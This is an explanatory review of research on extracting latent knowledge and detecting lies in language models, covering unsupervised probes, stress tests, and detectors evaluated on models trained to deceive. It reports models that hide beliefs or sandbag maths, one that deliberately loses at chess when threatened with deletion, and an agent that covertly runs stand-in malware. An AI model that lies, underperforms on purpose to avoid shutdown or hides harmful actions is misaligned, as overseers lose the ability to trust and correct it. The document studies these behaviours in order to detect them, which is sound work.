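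One completion in every pair is true and the other false, so their average doesn't show which is which. Both contain the planted word, so it remains in the average and the clusters can form around it. In a cluster of Banana reviews, the third coordinate in the table is 0 for every "positive" completion and 1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each group's average leaves 0 everywhere. A truth coordinate still varies if the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews, but if all the Banana reviews were positive, the same step would remove it too.

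The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, again with film reviews.

| Probe | Random words, usual normalization (%) | Random words, by cluster (%) | Alice's opinion, usual normalization (%) | Alice's opinion, by cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| Principal component | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

Probes fitted to correct labels reached 94 per cent accuracy with the random words and 85 per cent with Alice's opinion, so the new normalization removed much of the gap between CCS and these probes.

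Laurito and colleagues also found that distracting features generally had less effect than in the DeepMind experiments. Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B, though it influenced probes on other models more often. The researchers could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models.

Cluster normalization did not make probes less sensitive to the choice of prompt. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, the principal-component method was 66 per cent accurate with a plain prompt and 79 per cent with the instructions to Professor Smith, whichever normalization the researchers used. The supervised probe scored 81 per cent with both prompts, so the information was about equally easy to read in both cases. The instructions seem to have helped the principal-component method by making that information more prominent.

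### Prompts and probes on the same tests

Canavan and colleagues ran the same stress tests on prompts and probes in 2026. They used Llama 3.1 models with no training after pretraining and had them judge statements without written reasoning. In the table, "hard" questions come from the task of interest, and "easy" statements are about which of two numbers is larger.

| Method | Readout | What it uses |
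|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Prompt | No examples |
| Random few-shot | Prompt | Hard questions with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Prompt | Hard questions with the model's own labels |
| Random probe | Probe | No examples |
| CCS | Probe | Unlabelled hard questions |
| Principal component (PCA) | Probe | Unlabelled hard questions |
| Easy-to-hard | Probe | Labelled easy statements |
| CCS with easy labels | Probe | Unlabelled hard questions and labelled easy statements |
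| Ensemble weighted by consensus | Many probes | Unlabelled hard questions |
| Ensemble weighted by easy labels | Many probes | Labelled easy statements, plus unlabelled hard questions for PCA |
| Correct few-shot (ceiling) | Prompt | Correctly labelled hard questions |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Probe | Correctly labelled hard questions |

The first tests concern salient features, distinctions that a model represents so strongly that an unsupervised search tends to find them first. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model GSM8K problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and asked it to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. They made one solution in each pair, chosen at random, stand out in one of three ways.

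For the sycophancy test, the researchers added a remark from the user that a professor had given the solution's answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy. Putting the solution in the past or future tense changed most results by less than 2 points. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three cues. It is also the only one that would normally be evidence about the answer. If a model can't check the arithmetic without writing it out, a professor's opinion gives it some evidence that the answer is right, so part of the drop may come from a change in the model's own judgment.

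### Political leaning and toxicity

LIAR and Civil Comments already contain competing features, so the researchers did not have to add any. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. Most methods' answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Among the methods without correct labels for the task, only ensembles of PCA probes avoided this.

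The LIAR result counts more against prompting than ICM's failure on the poems about the sun, because the LIAR prompt names the concept the researcher wants and the model's "True" and "False" still did not correspond to it.

Civil Comments is a dataset of news-site comments labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and related features. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception this time. No method avoided the misleading feature on both datasets, and a researcher without labels could not have known which of the two exceptions to trust.

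### Unbalanced training data

CCS and the principal-component method should have trouble when nearly all the training questions have the same answer. Suppose a truth coordinate is 1 for true completions and 0 for false ones. With balanced data, the difference between a question's "Yes" and "No" completions after normalization is 1 or −1, so its variance is 1. If 99 of 100 questions have the answer "no", the difference is −0.02 for those 99 and 1.98 for the other, and the variance falls to 0.04. If all 100 have the answer "no", the variance is zero and neither method can find the coordinate.

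Canavan and colleagues tested this by changing the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, both methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which the researchers call surprising. One possible reason is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave variation along the truth direction even after normalization, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

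Their second task was closer to a practical use. It used a dataset called Ctrl-Z, which contains sequences of ten commands that GPT-4o mini ran on a computer. In some sequences the model tried to do an assigned task, and in others it pretended to while downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe.

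When 99 or 100 per cent of the Ctrl-Z training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, although its only labelled data was about which of two numbers is larger. The balance of the Ctrl-Z training data can't affect this probe, which never uses that data. But with the 8-billion-parameter model its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. This suggests that easy labels transfer better in a larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. No prompt in the study used the easy labels, so we can't tell whether worked examples about numbers would have worked as well as the probe.

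Many methods did badly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, attributes this to salient features such as length. This is compatible with the full paper's report that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. Individual sequences still vary in length, so a search can produce a probe that tracks length, which is useless because length is unrelated to malice.

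The dataset also has a flaw that could make a method look better than it is. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could identify some safe sequences by the weaker model's style.

### Questions without a right answer

A good method's scores should also reflect uncertainty when a claim is not clearly true or false. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. The method should give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political claims intermediate scores.

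AUROC on the mathematics problems measures only the ranking of the solutions, so the researchers added a measure of relative confidence. If *G* is the set of scores for GSM8K and *P* is the set for political claims, with averages *μG* and *μP*, then

*relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²]*

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. Suppose the scores for mathematics are 2 for correct solutions and −2 for wrong ones, in equal numbers, so that Var(*G*) is 4. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 1, the ideal result. If the political scores are also split equally between 2 and −2, it is 0.5. If they are split equally between 2 and 6, their average is 4, the last term in the denominator is 4, and relative confidence falls to 0.25. Relative confidence is therefore lower when the readout scores political claims as clearly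 true or false, and also when it mainly separates mathematics from politics.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but without correct labels for the task, no method reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but treated the political claims as ordinary factual ones and eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This can happen because the examples in its prompts have only two possible labels, and each round's answers become examples for the next.

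The CCS loss discourages uncertainty even about claims that are neither true nor false, because it penalizes scores of 0.5 as well as low scores for both completions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a third class, "neither", for statements that what the model has learned neither supports nor contradicts. It uses labelled examples to train probes to recognize this class.

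The ceilings in Canavan and colleagues' experiment also had labels for uncertainty: the few-shot prompt labelled political claims "indeterminate", and the supervised probe was trained with a target of 0.5 for them. The probe gave a good distribution of scores, which shows that a linear readout can be confident about one kind of text and not the other. But it may have learned to recognize politics, and might still be overconfident about a mathematics problem that is too hard for the model.

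### Ensembles and mixed objectives

Truth may still be among the next most salient features when the most salient one is something else. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the first principal components of the differences within contrast pairs.

The consensus method needs no labels. It adds probes one at a time, with a weight of 1 if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training questions and −1 otherwise. The negative weight flips probes that point the wrong way, so they don't cancel out the rest. But agreement among probes is not evidence of truth, because the consensus will follow political leaning if that affects most of the directions.

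The other method weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy statements. It subtracts 0.5 from each AUROC and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6, since *e*^((0.9 − 0.6)/0.1) is about 20.

PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels was worse than some other methods at ranking the solutions. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence worsened the results on GSM8K with the professor's opinion.

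A mixed objective trains a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and the supervised loss on the easy statements. The CCS loss should find features that matter in the hard questions, while the easy labels should exclude those unrelated to truth. Like the ensembles, this sometimes did better than the older methods but was not reliable.

Labels on easy examples can rule out a feature only if the feature varies across those examples. Statements about which of two numbers is larger have no political leaning, so a probe can give political leaning a large weight without making more mistakes on them. Labelled statements from both sides of politics would penalize that weight, but the researcher would first have to suspect that political leaning was a problem.

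The researchers also tried cluster normalization on GSM8K with the professor's opinion, but it didn't noticeably improve either CCS or PCA. The large gains that Laurito and colleagues found on film reviews may therefore depend on the dataset, the model or the kind of distraction.

### Limits of the tests

Canavan and colleagues tested only text prompts, so their results don't cover soft prompts, attention prefixes or fine-tuning. Training a soft prompt on the easy statements also wouldn't discourage it from relying on political leaning, but whether it would do so in practice is an open question. Canavan and colleagues also replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute. All the results come from one family of models, released in 2024, and truth may be more or less salient in stronger models.

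Some of the datasets are also artificial. The researchers say the contrast between school mathematics and political claims is unrealistically large, and that it led some methods to separate the two sources. They consider most of their datasets much more realistic than those in earlier stress tests. They also suggest, but did not try, labeling an unbalanced training set roughly with zero-shot prompts and then resampling it to restore the balance. This could fail if the rough labels follow a salient feature instead of the truth.

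### Why failures stay silent

A method that has found the wrong feature can still produce confident, consistent scores. Comparing it with another method may not expose the problem. On LIAR, prompts and probes both followed political leaning, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about the facts.

A researcher without labels can add a distracting feature to the text, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and check whether the method's answers change. If adding a professor's opinion reverses many of them, the method is unreliable on that kind of text. This check can detect only distractions the researcher thinks of, and a real dataset may contain a misleading feature that nobody has noticed.

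Suppose a company uses an unsupervised probe to search 10,000 command logs for attacks too subtle for its staff to recognize, but the probe has learned to detect long logs instead. It flags the 100 longest. The staff examine them, find nothing wrong and conclude there was no attack. They would reach the same conclusion if the probe worked and there had been no attack, or if it had correctly flagged an attack they couldn't recognize.

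## Tests on models that misreport what they know

The stress tests made the truth hard to find, but their models were not trained to hide it. Extraction methods matter most when a model has the right information but answers falsely. Researchers study this in models they train to answer falsely and in released models that give false answers about facts they know.

When a model misreports what it knows, a researcher may want to elicit the missing fact (get the model to state it) or only to flag a statement as false. Reliably flagging a false answer also reveals the true one if the question is yes-no, but not if it is open-ended. Prompts and fine-tuning can elicit facts. Probes can only flag false statements, as can follow-up questions such as "Did you lie?", which get the model to judge a statement but not to supply the correct one.

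### Models that make errors for Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's error depends on the true sum, so the model has to compute something close to that sum to produce his wrong answer. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

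For probes fitted under Alice's name and tested under Bob's, the researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each one recovered:

*share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers under his name, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct answers under Alice's name. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. When the researchers fitted it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent. On hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8.

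CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all questions under both names. The principal-component method fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Adding Bob's questions may have given the search another consistent feature to find, such as the answer the named character would give.

The activations held almost as much information about the correct answer under Bob's name as under Alice's. On the last layer, a probe fitted to correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862 under Bob's name and 0.867 under Alice's. Probes could also detect the truth where Bob's rule does not depend on it. On hard questions, the contrast-pair probe recovered 86 per cent of the gap in the sentence task and 81 per cent in the addition task.

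Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags suspicious answers without predicting the right ones. It measures how far the pattern of probe scores across all layers lies from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The two sets also differ in the name, so it may partly be responding to the name instead of the false answer.

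Anyone who knows that "Bob" triggers these models' errors can get the truth without a probe by writing "Alice" instead. The experiment did not test whether prefix search can find such a word when nobody knows the trigger, which is a harder problem.

### Honesty training and self-classification

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for eliciting honest answers and detecting lies, using a varied set of dishonest models. A summary of the study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports results across five settings. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent. To detect lies, the researchers asked each model to classify its own statements, which gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Models trained to lie could therefore still recognize many of their lies when asked separately. *Did you lie?* (Cooney,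 Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that one common type of linear probe performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Anthropic study.

Fine-tuning results are the hardest of these to interpret, because fine-tuning changes the model under study. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li examined models trained to obey a hidden instruction encoded in the user's prompt. ("Model organisms" are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw.) They warn that fine-tuning a model to report its own behaviour can erase the deception it is meant to reveal. A model that no longer follows hidden instructions can truthfully deny following them, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

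### Whether the model believes the opposite

A more basic objection is that a model trained to answer falsely may not believe the opposite of what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare some of these models to a stick insect, which misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably giving a learned response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They also point out that a model asked to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and that some prompts appear to change what a model believes.

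These problems matter most for research on deliberate deception. A model can still be used to test methods for extracting latent knowledge if it misreports a fact automatically rather than deliberately, as long as it still computes the fact. But if training or a prompt has changed what the model represents as true, there is no hidden fact to find.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then puts the model in a situation that encourages a different answer, and treats a contradiction as a lie. It reports that most leading models score well on truthfulness tests but often lie under pressure. Smith and colleagues question whether such contradictions are always lies, because many of the situations give the model a fictional role.

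Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive or underperform. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In several cases, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of the models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which, even before any such training, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17 to 27 per cent of the questions in three test sets.

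### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, starting from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One type of model assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The models mention the hidden belief in the reasoning they write out before answering, then deny it in the answer.

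To train each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the original model's responses under that prompt. Another model made small corrections. The researchers then trained the original model to produce the corrected responses without the prompt.

To check for the belief, they discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it, and they gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief was relevant but not asked about. For example, when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, which marks the speaker's gender in this sentence, the model wrote the feminine "allée". The gender models used the intended gender in 60 per cent of such tasks with Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent with Qwen 3.6. By comparison, the model from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that should assume a female user assumed a male one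 23 per cent of the time. The models that underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new questions.

The translation request elicits the hidden fact, while "Do you believe that I am male or female?" does not, because the training covered the direct question but left the belief available for other tasks. Someone who already suspects the secret can easily write such a request, but an auditor who doesn't suspect it would need luck or a broad search.

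Verifying that a model is lying also biases the test, because a researcher has to show that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that researchers can detect by reading the model's reasoning.

### Probes and follow-up questions on the same lies

The study compared three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

- The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, averages its scores over the tokens of the model's reply.
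- The Did-You-Lie probe first asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. It combines a prompt with a probe.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

For comparison, the researchers also tested the detectors on ordinary models prompted with instructions or encouragement to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

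| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. The Did-You-Lie probe had the highest balanced accuracy, but it had the same AUROC as the Apollo probe, so the two ranked lies above honest replies about equally well. Their balanced accuracy differed because of their cutoffs. The researchers set each cutoff so that the detector would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, and the Apollo probe's cutoff suited the new questions badly. An earlier result for the Apollo probe also depended on its cutoff. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent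 of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 per cent.

To find out what caused the decline, the researchers used the original prompts to make ordinary models hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions performed near chance even on these models, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline, possibly by changing the activations that follow the question about lying.

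A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's reasoning and its answer, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly due to selection, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The detector would be much less useful on a model that didn't write down its reasons.

Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each detector's balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose with the model's score on a general index of ability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Greater capability is therefore less likely to explain the poor result for probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the researchers did not measure how detection of trained lies changes with scale, and the models they trained to lie came from two closely related versions of Qwen.

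Cooney and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful as one of many auditing tools. The detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with 95 per cent probability". The study also did not train models to evade the detectors, and such training would probably lower the scores further.

### Eliciting censored facts

Censored models give researchers a ready-made test of methods for extracting latent knowledge. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax to suppress information on politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give true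 ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

The researchers selected 90 test questions on 12 subjects and compiled more than 1,500 true facts that a good answer might mention. GPT-4.1 mini, which is uncensored, supplied the facts, and a second model checked them. The main tests used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. For each method, the researchers generated ten responses per question and counted how many facts the responses mentioned or contradicted.

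Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably. The first was a text prompt without the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the assistant's. It presented a censored answer by a "Chinese AI", criticized it, and ended with "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. Without the markers, the model treats the text as a document to complete, and the final label leads it to write as a character who would tell the truth. Some completions still contained false statements, but presented them as examples of what a censored AI would write.

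Few-shot prompting also worked well. The researchers had each model answer questions from TruthfulQA, kept the correct answers, and put 16 of these exchanges before the sensitive question. Using more than 16 reduced the gain. Random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also helped noticeably, much as randomly labelled examples had on mathematics problems. The censorship training may be weaker in long conversations, so the examples' honesty may not account for most of the benefit.

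The third method was fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. It had the largest effect on the smaller model. Over ten responses, the original model revealed 26 per cent of the facts and the fine-tuned model 73 per cent. Training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, but by a smaller amount, which suggests that part of the effect comes from undoing the censorship training.

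None of these methods used training data or examples about the censored subjects, so the model could not have learned the missing facts from them. This rules out the main worry about trained soft prompts, which is that they can learn answers from their training labels. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that a text prompt can elicit latent knowledge that is missing from a model's usual answers.

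Prompting the model to continue the user's side of the conversation had revealed secrets in earlier studies, but here it made the answers less honest than usual. The smaller model tended to stop early, and the larger one went on to write another censored reply. A direct instruction to be honest worked better on one model than on the other, and no method eliminated false answers.

The choice of questions may have made elicitation easier, because the researchers preferred questions that a model sometimes answers truthfully over questions that it always refuses. A prompt then only has to make the truthful answers more frequent. For questions that a model always refuses, the researchers expect that removing the direction associated with refusal from the model's activations would work best.

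The researchers tried the two strongest prompting methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three models normally had honesty scores below 30 out of 100. Both prompts greatly raised these scores and the number of facts mentioned, and lowered the number of lies and refusals. They did not try fine-tuning or other methods that need access to the models' weights, because the models were too large.

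### Flagging censored answers

The same study tested whether the two smaller models could flag their own false answers. The best method was to present a model's answer to it as another model's and ask whether the answer was accurate. This was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini on the same task. The censored model could therefore judge statements that it would not correct when asked directly, though its judgments alone did not supply the missing facts.

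Asking the model in the original conversation whether its last response contained errors was less reliable. Qwen3-32B flagged more of its true answers as containing errors this way, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

The probes did worse than self-classification on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one, with much less computation. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on 306 pairs of identical statements. In one pair, the assistant states that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The researchers take the probes' success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent whether these answers are true. But the statements within a pair have the same truth value, so the probes could learn only what the instruction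 changed. They may detect an intention to be inaccurate, or a role usually associated with that intention.

The researchers also chose the layer and instruction wording using labelled evaluation data, including answers to ten development questions about censored subjects. They excluded answers that their honesty measures classified inconsistently. Both choices could make the probes look more reliable than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

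### Lies under pressure

A censored model gives false answers because of its training. A prompt can also make an ordinary model contradict itself, as the misleading additions to questions did in the tests of CCS. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of true and false answers from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings.

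In one setting, a model has to find a chess move that leads to mate in two. With an ordinary prompt, it chooses the right move. When the prompt threatens it with deletion if it plays too well, it chooses a wrong move and repeats that choice when challenged. The researcher can elicit the right move by removing the threat from the prompt. A neutral prompt doesn't remove censorship, because the censorship is in the model's weights.

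The researchers then tested how well models could flag such lies without training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording, and smaller models were near chance. Asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?" for models of all sizes. In the simplest versions of these questions, the third-person one let the model write an explanation and give a score from 1 to 100, while the direct one asked for a single letter, so some of the advantage may come from the extra reasoning.

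Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma models to correctly answer the question about lying. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than prompting alone. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. A detector trained on one form of pretended inability transferred to deliberately bad chess, but those trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-playing. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of each setting.

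Another possible reason is that the model can't report what caused its answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt had a star next to each correct option, and the model then picked a wrong option because that option had a star. When asked why, it gave a plausible argument that never mentioned the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the explanation is a mistake rather than an attempt to hide the cause, and no follow-up question could elicit the real cause.

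The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them with full information about each case. Many apparent cases of agreeing with the user were random variation between answers. Even the high scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a detector may have learned the labelling procedure as well as the lies.

### A contest between lie detectors

Nineteen teams competed in July 2026 to detect lies by versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. EleutherAI took part and reported results for the organizers' baseline methods on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table gives AUROC for each model on Iris and the average over the three models on Notus.

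| Method | Nemotron, Iris | Qwen, Iris | Gemma, Iris | Average, Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model as judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.556 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.543 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.523 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.569 |

The follow-up probe was almost perfect on Qwen but no better than guessing on Nemotron. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.338 on Gemma, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In EleutherAI's wider tests, all five linear probes also showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one new dataset. Without labels, a researcher could not tell that such a probe's scores need flipping.

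Self-evaluation also performed at chance, though it succeeded on the censored Qwen models. The contest used different prompts and models fine-tuned to lie in various styles, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, the result shows that one can't assume a model will recognize its own false statements when asked.

EleutherAI's best method relied mainly on a separate judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then listed the factual claims in the reply and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. The judge alone reached an average AUROC of 0.926 over both datasets. Adding the suspect model's own evaluation, and in a few cases a probe, raised this to 0.945. EleutherAI used the probe only when the model had worked with external tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. Another team beat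 both scores on the last day.

The judge's success reveals little about latent knowledge, because the judge works out the right answer from its own knowledge. It can flag a false claim about a well-known fact, and even supply the fact, without any help from the suspect model. EleutherAI doubts that such a judge would help with a stronger model whose conclusions the judge cannot check. It also warns that a model working on a long task can mislead people by leaving a result out of its report or distorting the result's importance. Such a report may contain no clearly false claim, so researchers would find it hard to label it a lie, let alone detect it.
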